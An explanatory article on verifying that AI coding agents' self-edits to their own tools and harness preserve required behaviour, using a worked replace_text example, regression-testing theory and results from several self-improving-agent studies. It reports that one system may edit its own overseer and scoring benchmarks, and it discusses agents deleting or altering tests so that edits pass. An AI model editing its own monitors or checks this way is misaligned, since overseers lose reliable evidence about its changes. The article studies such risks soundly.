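# Checking that an AI agent's edits to its own tools preserve what the tools must do

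## How AI agents edit their own tools

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. On its own, it can describe a repair to a computer program but cannot open the file and make the repair. An AI agent combines a language model with software that acts on the model's output. For example, the model writes the request "open this file", and the software opens the file and returns its contents to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Engineers call this software the harness. It supplies the model's prompts (instructions), tools and memory, and the control loop that determines when to call the model again. A tool is a program that the agent can call, such as a file editor or a test runner.

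A harness consists of code and text, and agents can write both, so an agent can rewrite parts of the software it runs on. A lasting change of this kind is a self-edit. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-edits from a coding agent's ordinary work. Repairing a failing program leaves the agent unchanged for its next task, whereas a self-edit carries over to later work.

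Anyone who adopts a self-edit needs to know whether the changed software still does what it had to do before. Programmers mostly check this by running tests. Tests answer only part of the question, and they answer less of it when an agent changes its own tools, because those tools may be used in the testing.

### One self-edit, step by step

Suppose an agent can change a file only by rewriting the whole file. In one of a batch of programming tasks, it needs to change a single line in a file of two thousand lines. It rewrites all two thousand, accidentally leaves out a function, and fails the task. The harness records the failure in its log.

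A language model, either the agent's own or a separate one, then reads the log and proposes an editor that replaces one passage and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent writes this editor as it would write code for any other task. The harness tests the new editor, or runs the whole modified agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a set way of checking the answers. A self-edit must meet a condition, called the acceptance rule, before it replaces the current version. If the edit passes, the agent uses the new editor from then on, including for its next change to the editor itself.

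Zhou and colleagues put the adoption step in a formula. Write A(t) for the agent after t rounds and Ã(t+1) for the version it proposes next. Then

A(t+1) = Ã(t+1) if the acceptance rule admits the proposal, and A(t+1) = A(t) otherwise.

The formula does not specify the rule, which is where most of the difficulty lies. According to the survey, a successful repair is a result about one piece of software under the conditions that somebody checked. The self-edit may later affect many tasks that nobody checked. A misleading note in the agent's memory harms the tasks in which the agent looks it up, whereas a faulty rule in the control loop can affect every task that passes through the harness.

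### Two systems from 2025

The idea of a self-rewriting program is older than language models. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged such proofs impossible in practice for most changes and used benchmark results instead. Their system and the one described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) became the first widely cited coding agents that rewrite their own code. Both teams measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects that uses tests to determine whether an agent's fix works.

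The Self-Improving Coding Agent may edit its entire codebase. That includes its tools, its prompts, the helper agents it can call, and the overseer, a model that checks every thirty seconds or so whether the agent is stuck or off course. The same codebase also holds two of the benchmarks that score each version. After every round the system scores the new version and stores it, and the best version so far makes the next edit. "Best" means the highest utility U, which Robeyns and colleagues define as

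U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s).

Cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and U falls by half if the agent runs out of time. Under this rule, saving one dollar per problem offsets a loss of five percentage points in the benchmark score. A version that is cheaper but somewhat worse at its job can therefore replace the current one.

Over fifteen rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the agent's score on fifty SWE-bench Verified tasks rose unevenly from 17% to 53%. Version 12 scored 44%, version 13 scored 27%, and version 14 scored 53%. Version 4 scored 16 points higher than version 3 on SWE-bench Verified but 10 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. With only fifty problems in each set, some of this variation is probably luck, and a single weighted score is not enough to distinguish luck from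 a real loss.

The Darwin Gödel Machine may edit its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the procedure that stores versions and picks the next one to modify. In each round, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a failed task and describes one improvement in the style of a bug report. The chosen version then implements that improvement in its own code. o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign in the logs and edits they read that the agent had hard-coded answers.

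A new version joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if its score has not improved. Almost any archived version can become the parent of a new one, so development can continue from an earlier version after a poor edit. High scores and few working offspring both make a version more likely to be chosen. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. When the original agent made all the edits, the best score was 39.0%, so part of the gain came from letting the improved agents do the editing. Keeping old versions mattered more, since a run that kept only the latest working version reached 23.0%.

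In the same experiments, only 51.3% of the versions that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated had basic code-editing ability. Every parent had this ability, so nearly half of the self-edits seem to have destroyed it in one step. Such a loss is easy to catch because the agent then fails at almost everything. An edit that breaks the editor for one kind of file would probably be accepted, and later systems apply stricter acceptance rules partly for that reason.

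Both systems were built to produce versions that perform better, but the benchmark scores that steer them only weakly predicted how well a version's descendants later performed. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. In the paper's own run of the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the system hit repeated errors after using 45% of its computing budget.

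Both runs relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so their headline gains are dated and their starting scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The two designs still matter because they clearly show what an acceptance rule can leave out.

### How common self-edits have become

Zhou and colleagues count 108 published methods by which coding agents update themselves: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, with the third quarter of 2026 still incomplete. They selected the methods by hand, so the counts reflect research activity, not how well the methods work. Some methods update the agent while it is still working on a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes Live-SWE-agent as the first software agent to evolve while it runs, chiefly by changing its tools. Its reported score on SWE-bench Verified is 75.4%,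 against 70.6% for the comparison agent.

Commercial products are more cautious. Of the fourteen that Zhou and colleagues list, eleven limit lasting updates to memory, skills and similar material, while the other three also update how the agent organises its work. Google's Gemini CLI drafts memory changes and skills but doesn't apply them until a person has reviewed them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers all merged code, so it does not measure agents' edits to their own tools. It does suggest that at a company whose agents change their own harness, agents already write most of the code around it.

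### Tests, assertions and oracles

One of the edits behind the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent illustrates the usual check on a code change, which comes from software engineering. The edit added a function that inspects a patch (a set of changes to files) before the agent submits it. If the patch is empty or touches only test files, the function rejects it and the agent tries again. The edit also added five tests.

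A test is code that runs a program on a chosen input and checks the outcome with an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. One of the five tests gives the function an empty patch and asserts that the function rejects it. A test suite is a collection of tests that run together. An oracle is whatever is used to judge whether an output is right. In this suite, the assertions are the oracle. If a new program has to produce the same output as a reference program, the reference program may be the oracle instead.

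A regression occurs when a change removes a required behaviour. A regression test is a test that passed before the change and runs again after it, so the five tests become regression tests when a later self-edit alters the function.

The function recognises a test file only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends in `_test.py`. The path `package/tests/test_io.py` meets none of these conditions, so the function counts a patch that changes only that file as a change to the source code. None of the suite's five tests covers such a path.

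### The running example: replace_text

Both 2025 systems began with an editor that could only overwrite whole files, and both soon built a finer one. The agent of Robeyns and colleagues wrote editing tools based on differences and line ranges, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added the replacement of a chosen string. The invented tool `replace_text(path, old, new)` belongs to the same family, and it is small enough to specify completely:

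- If `old` occurs exactly once in the file (counting matches that do not overlap), the tool replaces it with `new`.
- Otherwise the tool returns an error and leaves the file unchanged.
- Every other byte of the file stays as it was.

The first version works on raw bytes, the numbers that a file consists of on disk:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def replace_text(path, old, new):
    data = Path(path).read_bytes()
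    if data.count(old.encode()) != 1:
        return "error: need exactly one match"
    Path(path).write_bytes(data.replace(old.encode(), new.encode()))
    return "ok"
```

Three tests check the tool. Each compares the tool's reply with the expected reply, and compares the whole file, byte for byte, with the expected contents. The symbol `\n` stands for a Unix line ending.

| Test | File before | Call | Expected result |
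|---|---|---|---|
| One match | `port = 80\nhost = a\n` | replace `80` with `8080` | "ok"; file is `port = 8080\nhost = a\n` |
| No match | `port = 80\nhost = a\n` | replace `443` with `8080` | an error; file unchanged |
| Two matches | `x = 1\ny = 1\n` | replace `1` with `2` | an error; file unchanged |

Now the agent finds a failure in its logs. It tried to change a word that occurred twice, received the bare error several times over, and ran out of time. It proposes an error message that lists the lines on which the word occurs. Lines are easier to handle in text than in bytes, so the agent rewrites the tool to read and write text:

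```python
def replace_text(path, old, new):
    text = Path(path).read_text()
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        lines = [i for i, s in enumerate(text.splitlines(), 1) if old in s]
        return f"error: need exactly one match, found on lines {lines}"
    Path(path).write_text(text.replace(old, new))
    return "ok"
```

All three tests pass on a Linux machine. They check only that a refusal starts with the word "error", and together they execute every line of the new code. If the acceptance rule requires a passing test suite, the agent adopts the edit.

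The new version has nevertheless lost a required behaviour. Unix systems end a line with a line feed, `\n`, while Windows traditionally uses a carriage return and a line feed, `\r\n`. When Python reads a file as text, it turns every `\r\n` into `\n`, and when it writes text, it uses the machine's own line ending, which is `\n` on Linux. If a file contains `port = 80\r\nhost = a\r\n` and `80` is replaced with `8080`, the old tool produces `port = 8080\r\nhost = a\r\n`. The new one produces `port = 8080\nhost = a\n`, dropping both carriage returns, although the third rule requires every other byte to stay the same.

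The assertions are strict enough to catch the changed line endings. The first test would fail if its input file had Windows line endings. Even with the existing file, it would fail on a Windows machine, because Python would write `\r\n` into a file that should contain only `\n`. The suite passes because every test file has Unix endings and the tests run on Linux. In use, the tool still returns "ok", and a one-word change to a thousand-line Windows file can appear in the project's history as a thousand changed lines.

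## What counts as required behaviour

The lost carriage returns count as a regression only because of the third rule for `replace_text`. Without that rule, someone could defend the new line endings as a harmless change. Before anyone can judge an edit, they have to settle what it should preserve, and there are four candidates:

- the written specification;
- the behaviour of the current version, meaning everything the tool happens to do now;
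- the behaviour that callers rely on, where the callers include the harness, other tools and the language model itself;
- the behaviour that the tests check.

On most calls the four agree. If the byte-based version of `replace_text` is the current one, each pair still comes apart somewhere.

| Pair | Where the two differ |
|---|---|
| Specification and current version | A missing file contains no match, so the tool should return an error. It raises an exception instead, which stops the program unless the caller catches it. |
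| Specification and callers | The harness uses that exception as its cue to create the file. |
| Specification and tests | The first test expects the reply "ok". The specification has no rule about the reply on success. |
| Current version and callers | Replacing a word with itself updates the file's modification time. No caller looks at it. |
| Current version and tests | The tool keeps Windows line endings. No test file has any. |
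| Callers and tests | The harness retries only if the reply is exactly "error: need exactly one match". The tests check only the first word. |

The missing file is a bug that a caller depends on. Suppose the harness contains this code:

```python
try:
    reply = replace_text(path, old, new)
except FileNotFoundError:
    Path(path).write_text(new)
    reply = "ok"
```

A later self-edit corrects the bug, so the tool returns "error: no such file". The tool now follows its specification more closely and all three tests pass, but the harness never reaches the line that creates the file. The earlier edit, which added line numbers to the error message, causes a similar failure. The message no longer matches the exact text that the harness compares it with, so the harness stops retrying.

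### Hyrum's law

Programmers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. *Software Engineering at Google* says that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

Their example is the order in which a program reads items out of a hash table, a common structure for storing data. Java's documentation explicitly guarantees no particular order. eaftan (2021), in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, recalls from work on Java upgrades that the order stayed the same for years at a time and programs came to depend on it by accident. Some tests asserted the order, though the specification did not require it. When Java 7 changed the order, the developers of JUnit, a testing framework, wrote an order matching Java 6 into their own specification. eaftan's team instead made the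 order random so that nobody could rely on it again. Even so, Google's engineers know of code that uses the random order as a source of random numbers.

McCue, in an online book about Java, objects that the law cannot be literally true, since a program has more observable properties than there are people to depend on them. For example, hardly anyone relies on how many degrees a program heats the processor. The objection is fair, and it makes the problem more manageable for an agent editing its own tools. The agent can search its harness for calls to `replace_text` and update them in the same edit, which the maintainers of a public library usually cannot do. The search may still miss a note in the agent's memory about what a certain error message means.

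Many tests can still miss what users need most. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes a web application for which Claude wrote 113 new tests, covering tournaments, badges, tutorials and more, but not posting. When a later repair to the login checks affected every server route and every page, the new tests could not show whether people could still post.

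### Equivalence and preservation

The strictest demand on an edit is that nothing changes. Write B(T, x) for everything observable that tool T does on input x: its reply and its side effects, such as changes to files. The input includes the arguments, the file as it was before the call, and relevant settings of the machine. Two versions T and T′ are fully equivalent if

B(T′, x) = B(T, x) for every input x.

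The edit to the error message fails this condition because it is meant to change the reply. In *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), Michael Feathers gives four reasons for changing software: adding a feature, fixing a bug, improving the design and using fewer resources. Only the last two leave outward behaviour unchanged, according to Drew University's *Notes from Working Effectively with Legacy Code by Michael Feathers*. An acceptance rule requiring full equivalence would reject every new feature and bug fix. It could also reject speed-ups, because *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) counts running time among the things a tester can observe.

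A more useful demand names what has to stay. Let R be a set of requirements, each of which is either true or false of a given input and the behaviour that follows. An edit from T to T′ preserves R if

for every r in R and every input x, whenever r(x, B(T, x)) is true, r(x, B(T′, x)) is true as well.

If R is the three rules of `replace_text`, the text-based version fails on a file with Windows line endings, because the old version followed the third rule there and the new one breaks it. If the agent fixes the line endings, the longer error message passes, because R requires an error but does not specify its wording. The new version may keep old faults, since the condition covers only inputs on which the old version met R.

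Choosing R still means deciding what people want from the tool. Adding "a missing file raises an exception" would protect the harness but contradict the second rule. Somebody has to either amend the specification or correct the tool and its caller together. R may also include limits on quality or cost that can't be expressed as a test of a single function.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Given a tool T and any program P, one can build a version T′ of the tool that runs P, discards the result, and then does what T does. Leaving running time aside, T′ is equivalent to T exactly when P eventually stops. A procedure that decided equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

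Whether an edit preserves the behaviour required by R is the right question, but it is undecidable for the same reason. If P never stops, T′ never replaces anything and breaks the first rule. No checker can therefore work for every pair of versions, though a proof may still be possible for a particular pair. Testing every input is also infeasible, since there are about 1.5 × 10^48 different files of just twenty bytes.

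### The oracle problem

Testers therefore try a sample of inputs, and for each one they need an oracle to judge the result. Finding a reliable oracle is often harder than finding inputs. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. People often write programs because they do not know the answer. The result of `replace_text` is easy to judge because a person can work out the expected file by hand. It is much harder to say which five notes a harness should have retrieved from a memory of thousands.

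Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict, which nobody has outside trivial cases. They call a real oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Kaner describes the two corresponding mistakes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. In a miss, the tester believes a faulty program has passed, and in a false alarm, that a correct program has failed.

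Regression testing avoids much of this difficulty by assuming, as Barr and colleagues point out, that the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing functions. This assumption has mixed results for `replace_text`. Comparing the new version's output with the old version's immediately reveals the lost carriage returns, but it also raises a false alarm over the longer error message. When the file is missing, the comparison passes a new version that keeps the old bug and flags one that fixes it.

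Whether the old verdicts still apply depends on the purpose of the edit. Write D(i) for the oracle that judges version i. In Barr and colleagues' scheme, an edit that only corrects a fault leaves the desired behaviour alone, so D(i+1) = D(i). A new feature adds verdicts, ΔD, to the old ones:

D(i+1) = D(i) ∪ ΔD.

If the requirements change, ΔD replaces the old verdicts on the inputs it covers, and D(i) still applies to all other inputs. Suppose the owner of `replace_text` decides that it should replace every match instead of refusing when there are several. The test with two matches must then require "ok" and a changed file, because a correct edit would fail the old version. The tests for one match and no match still apply.

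### Tests that record current behaviour

Much working software has no specification complete enough to supply an oracle. For such software, Feathers proposes characterisation tests, which record what the code does now. *Empirical characterization testing* (Seemann, 2025) repeats the procedure. The programmer runs the code in a test with an assertion that is sure to fail, reads the actual behaviour from the failure message, and changes the assertion to expect that behaviour, then does the same for the next case.

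Applied to a file with Windows line endings, the recipe produces a test that would have caught the text-based edit. Applied to a missing file, it produces this:

```python
import pytest

def test_missing_file():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        replace_text("missing.txt", "80", "8080")
```

The test now passes only if the bug remains, so a self-edit that makes the tool follow its second rule will fail. This helps the harness that creates files this way but hinders anyone trying to make the tool follow its specification. The test doesn't show which of the two its writer had in mind.

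In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers treats characterisation tests as descriptions of existing behaviour rather than statements of correctness. He thinks programmers need to know when they change that behaviour, whether or not they think it is right. He also suggests going back to the tests to tighten their conditions as people decide what the behaviour should be. If a failing characterisation test simply blocks an edit, nobody makes that decision.

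Agents make the problem more pressing because they write many tests quickly. In Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You* (2026), Jenn Cooper warns that tests written around a poor design make it harder to remove, and that the next agent will probably copy that design. Her company runs a nightly check for tests that enforce design choices it has since rejected. She admits that such checks miss things and still need human judgement.

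### Separating intended change from required constancy

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) defines required behaviour in a written specification, which one coding agent turns into tests. A second coding agent can see some tests, and it revises the prompt and tool descriptions of the agent being built until that agent passes them. Other tests stay hidden and measure how well the result generalises.

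Each of Rehan's four specifications also has a version 2 with two or three coordinated changes. A customer-support agent, for example, gains a tool for flagging abuse, and an agent that approves expenses must now consult a manager about amounts above a cap. The second coding agent starts from the version 1 prompt and works only against version 2 tests. Once it has finished, Rehan runs the version 1 invariant tests, which cover behaviour that both versions must have and which the coding agent never saw during the update. The Spec Update Regression Score (SURS) is the share that pass:

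SURS = |{t ∈ T : t passes on A₂}| / |T|

Here T is the set of version 1 invariant tests and A₂ is the version 2 agent. If 38 of 40 tests pass, the score is 95%.

Seven of the twelve attempts at version 2 succeeded, with a mean score of 97.2%. The support agent averaged 94.2%, and the expenses agent scored 100% but had only one successful run. The seven successful agents passed only 77.7% of the hidden tests for version 2, whereas the successful version 1 agents had passed 97.3% of theirs. In these runs, the agents were better at preserving old behaviour than at generalising the new behaviour.

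The 97.2% excludes the five attempts that failed, two because of conflicting tests and three because the coding agent ran out of attempts. It may also slightly understate preservation, because the formula divides by all the invariant tests, including any that the version 1 agent already failed. Part of the missing 2.8% may therefore be old failures rather than regressions. The score gives every test the same weight, although losing an identity check matters far more than losing a minor formatting rule. The number is an early estimate because it comes from four specifications, with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every role. The separation carries over directly to self-edits, where it means writing down what should change and scoring what should not change with tests that played no part in making the edit.

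### Is the test suite the specification?

Rehan's method treats the written specification as the authority and the tests as its implementation. Turnbull (2026) takes nearly the opposite position in *the tests are the code now*. He argues that agents "compile" programs from tests, and that the code becomes a black box people rarely need to read. He attributes agents' failures to missing tests.

There is a good case for defining required behaviour by tests rather than prose. Prose is ambiguous, and writing a test forces the writer to choose one meaning. Rehan found that one coding agent could read the same vague policy in two ways and write contradictory tests, which made the specification impossible to satisfy until someone added concrete examples. Also, if the acceptance rule consists of running the test suite, a written requirement can't block an edit unless a test checks it.

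But Turnbull's own explanation of failure undermines the strict version of the view. A test can be missing only if the tool has a requirement that the suite does not yet cover. If the three tests were the whole specification of `replace_text`, dropping the carriage returns would break nothing, and a new test for Windows files would add a requirement. Yet the new test seems to uncover a fault, and anyone who had just lost the line endings of a thousand-line file would call the loss a fault.

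The suite also doesn't specify most of the program's behaviour. Turnbull observes that a model can produce a login screen without detailed instructions because it has a default idea of what "correct" means. Those defaults determine whatever the tests don't specify, and they can change from one edit to the next. Reading a file as bytes and reading it as text are both reasonable defaults in Python, and the three tests did not constrain which one the agent chose.

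## What a passing regression test shows

The three tests for `replace_text` passed on both the byte-based and text-based versions, even though the text-based version drops carriage returns. The tests correctly showed that the new version handles three particular inputs, but anyone who adopts the edit because they passed is assuming that it also handles many others.

### The inference from a single test

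The first test replaces `80` with `8080` in a two-line file. Let x stand for everything that goes into this call, including the file and the machine's settings, and let r be the rule that the tool replaces a single match. The argument from the test to the survival of r has four premises:

1. The test passed on the old version.
2. The same test passes on the new version.
3. Its oracle is right, so the assertions accept the result only if the tool obeyed r.
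4. The tool and the test are deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same result.

The edit has therefore preserved r on x. In the notation of the preservation condition, r(x, B(T, x)) and r(x, B(T′, x)) are both true.

Premises 2 and 3 establish that the new tool behaved correctly in the observed run, and premise 4 extends this to later runs on the same input. Premise 1 is needed to conclude that the edit preserved this behavior, but it doesn't support the claim that the new tool is correct. It matters most when a test fails, because a failure counts against an edit only if the test passed before the edit.

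Weak assertions undermine premise 3. The tests for no match and two matches accept any reply that starts with "error", so passing them is no evidence that the reply has the exact wording the harness looks for. False alarms don't weaken the argument from a pass. Premise 2 fails if the agent has altered or deleted the test in the meantime.

### From tested inputs to untested ones

None of this says anything about a second input y. To reach it, the argument needs another premise:

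if r(x, B(T′, x)) is true, then r(y, B(T′, y)) is true for every y in the same class as x.

Testers divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, such as "files with exactly one match", and try one or two inputs from each class. They rely on the uniformity hypothesis, which is the assumption that if the program handles those inputs correctly, it handles the rest of the class correctly too.

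A Unix file could stand in for a Windows file when testing the byte-based tool, because that tool copies line endings like any other bytes. The text-based tool converts line endings, so the two kinds of file now need separate tests. The edit therefore broke both a required behaviour and the assumption that had made the existing tests sufficient. Tests that are adequate for one version of a tool may not be adequate for the next, even if they all pass.

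Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. Since nobody can try every input, he concluded that confidence in a program has to come from examining how it works. The uniformity hypothesis needs the same kind of support. Passing tests on Unix files, however many, don't justify it for Windows files, but someone reading the code who notices that `read_bytes` has become `read_text` has a reason to doubt it.

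### Pass-to-pass and fail-to-pass tests

Running a test on both versions gives one of four outcomes.

| Old version | New version | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The edit has not removed anything this test can detect |
| Fail | Pass | The edit has added a behaviour or corrected a fault |
| Pass | Fail | Regression, unless the requirement has changed |
| Fail | Fail | An old fault remains |

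SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified, attaches two lists of tests to each issue. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the human developers' fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. The first list checks whether an agent solved the issue, and the second checks whether it broke something else. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) points out that SWE-bench's software runs both lists, but its leaderboards do not show how many pass-to-pass tests each agent broke.

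As evidence, a fail-to-pass test has the advantage that somebody has seen it fail, so it can reject at least one wrong program. A pass-to-pass test may never have failed. One that asserts only that `replace_text` returns a non-empty reply passes on every version that returns "ok" or any error message.

An agent that edits its own tools has no human fix to compile the two lists from. It can take every test that passes on the current version as pass-to-pass, but some of those tests will check for behaviour that the edit is meant to change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) follows real projects through twenty successive changes. By the last change, the developers' own later work had made 24.5% of the earlier fail-to-pass tests obsolete. A rule that required every old test to pass would therefore have rejected some of the developers' own changes.

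### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs of the same code and fails on others, which violates premise 4. Common causes are timing, network connections and the order in which tests run. For instance, two tests of `replace_text` that use the same temporary file may overwrite each other's data when they run in parallel.

Flaky tests make it hard to set a rule for accepting edits. If a harness has 200 independent tests and each fails at random in 1% of runs, all 200 pass together only 13% of the time, so a rule that requires a clean run would reject most harmless edits. The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept a later pass, but this also hides intermittent regressions. If an edit makes the tool fail on half its calls, a test that gets three attempts will still pass at least once with a probability of 7/8.

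It is safer to find flaky tests before using them to check an edit. Cuadron and Gupta ran the tests three times before each developer's change and three times after it, and a test had to pass all six runs to count as pass-to-pass. This removes badly flaky tests but can miss mildly flaky ones, since a test that fails one run in ten still passes all six runs 53% of the time. Of the 4,787 failures they later recorded, 60 included a failing test that passed when rerun.

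### Choosing which tests to run

A large test suite may take hours to run, and an agent may edit its tools many times a day. Regression test selection runs only the tests that an edit can affect. It relies on a dependency map, which records which tests use which parts of the code. If the agent changes `replace_text.py`, the map should list the tool's own three tests and the tests of everything that calls it.

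Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold, who worked out the theory of test selection in the 1990s, call a selection method safe if it keeps every test that could reveal a fault in the new version. Their method compares the two versions' control-flow graphs, which show the orders in which instructions can run. It selects every test that reached a point on the old version where the graphs differ. A test that never reaches a difference executes the same instructions on both versions, so it must give the same result.

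The guarantee assumes that the old version gave the right result on each test and that only the code has changed, not the machine, data or timing. It also covers only faults that the full suite would have found, so safe selection would have missed the lost carriage returns too.

Agent harnesses often load tools in a way that breaks the map. A typical harness finds a tool by name while it runs:

```python
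import importlib

def call_tool(name, *args):
    module = importlib.import_module(f"tools.{name}")
    return getattr(module, name)(*args)
```

A test of the harness's retry logic may reach `replace_text` through this function. No import statement connects the test to `replace_text.py`, so a map built by reading the source code omits the link. The edit that lengthens the error message then passes because the only test that would have shown that the harness no longer retries is not run.

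In 2015 Milos Gligoric and colleagues proposed recording which files each test opens, which would recover the missing link. This doesn't help with files created after the recording. If the harness loads everything in its `tools` folder, a new file there can replace an existing tool, and the old record has no entry for it unless it also tracks the folder's contents. The files a test opens may also differ from run to run when a language model chooses which tool to call. For most agents, it makes sense to run selected tests for quick feedback during an edit and the full suite before adopting it.

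### An experiment with test maps

Alonso and colleagues built a selection tool for coding agents. Its name stands for Test-Driven Agentic Development, and it has nothing to do with Rehan's method of the same acronym. The tool reads a Python project and links files, functions, classes and tests in a graph, partly by matching file names such as `test_foo.py` and `foo.py`. It then scores each test that a changed file might affect:

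score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c

Here w is a weight for the kind of link, and c is the confidence in that link. A direct test of the changed code has w = 0.95 and c = 1, for a score of 0.965. A test that only imports the changed file scores 0.485. The agent gets the result as a searchable text file, along with twenty lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair what fails.

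This selection is not safe in Rothermel and Harrold's sense. It follows call chains for at most three steps and selects at most fifty tests by default. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect calls that a program resolves only at run time.

The experiment tested the method on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model running on consumer hardware. In one group of runs, the model had no extra help. In another, it was told to write tests before the code, but not which existing tests mattered.

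| | No extra help | Test-first instructions | Short instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Share of tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The fall from 6.08% to 1.82% comes mostly from two issues in the astronomy library astropy, so it is weaker evidence for targeted tests than it appears, and the last row did not improve. On one issue, the unaided agent broke all 322 pass-to-pass tests, while the agent with the map broke 12. On the other, the unaided agent broke all 80, and the agent with the map submitted no patch. Together, these issues account for 390 of the 407 additional tests that the unaided agent broke. Without them, the rates are 1.81% for the unaided agent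 and 1.74% for the agent with the map.

Removing the worst failures, which a safeguard may have prevented, biases the comparison against the safeguard. But the calculation shows that the headline result depends on two cases, and Alonso and colleagues report no significance tests. The rise to 9.94% also depends on a few cases, since four issues account for 683 of the 799 broken tests. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the rise occurred because the long instructions left a small model less room for useful context and because the agent attempted more ambitious fixes. Larger models may react differently. In a second trial, with another small model and 25 issues, no patch broke anything with or without the map.

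The experiment makes it plausible that a map helps an agent notice widespread damage. If a patch breaks all 322 tests, running any one of them reveals the problem. The experiment offers little evidence that a map prevents the loss of a single behaviour.

The team also let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edit the selection tool for fifteen rounds. If an edit failed a unit test (a test of one small part of the code), the loop reversed it immediately. Otherwise, the new version attempted ten issues, and the loop reversed the edit if that version resolved fewer than the best version so far. Four edits survived, and the share of issues resolved rose from 12% to 60%. An edit that tied the best score could stay, so the loop could have kept a version that resolved one new issue but failed on one that the best version had resolved.

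### Agents that break their own earlier work

BOBA measures what happens when an agent keeps building on code that it wrote earlier, which single issues cannot show. It uses 280 chains of twenty requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta gave each chain to agents based on ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked the result, and the agent never found out whether it had passed.

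A protected test in BOBA is one that passed on the code the agent received and does not belong to the new request. If the test fails, is deleted or is skipped after the agent handles the request, that counts as a regression. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, at least one protected test broke at some point. The agents satisfied the tests for 66% to 84% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of chains of requests ended with every test passing.

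In 1,111 of the 1,251 failures in which a protected test broke, the broken tests covered the agent's own work on an earlier request in the same chain. Among first failures of this kind, that request was typically three steps back. In 38.5% of all first failures, every test for the new request passed and only older behaviour was lost. An acceptance rule that ran only the new tests would have accepted those changes.

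One case involved cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are short markers that a programmer writes above a function. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone, and GPT-5.6 implemented this correctly. Request 9 asked for decorators that could be stacked on one function. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 found from the project's history that the latest commit had added the decorators, and concluded that there were no earlier requirements to preserve. It changed the two decorators to only store definitions for the third to collect, so a function without the third never became a command. The new version passed the 41 visible tests for that part of the library and the hidden test for request 9, but failed two of the 197 protected tests. Cuadron and Gupta chose this case for its clarity, and five other models handled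 request 9 correctly on their first attempts.

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing local run failed the request's hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% against 8.6%). Of the submissions that failed those tests, 59% followed a passing local run. The agents mostly tested what they had just written, and they could not run the hidden tests from earlier requests because those tests were not in the project.

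That last condition makes BOBA harsher than a well-run project, where the tests for earlier requests stay in the suite. In a separate comparison, Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier tests visible, and success on the next request rose by four to five percentage points for the two models with clean data. Some of that gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed, rather than from protection against regressions.

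A model acting as judge attributed 795 of the 4,787 recorded failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, rather than to the agent. BOBA cannot detect the loss of behaviour that no hidden test covers, so the number of failures it missed is unknown.

What broke usually stayed broken. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again later, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from clean code. The rate of first failures stayed roughly constant along the chain. If h is that rate per request, the chance of completing all twenty without a failure is about

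(1 − h)^20.

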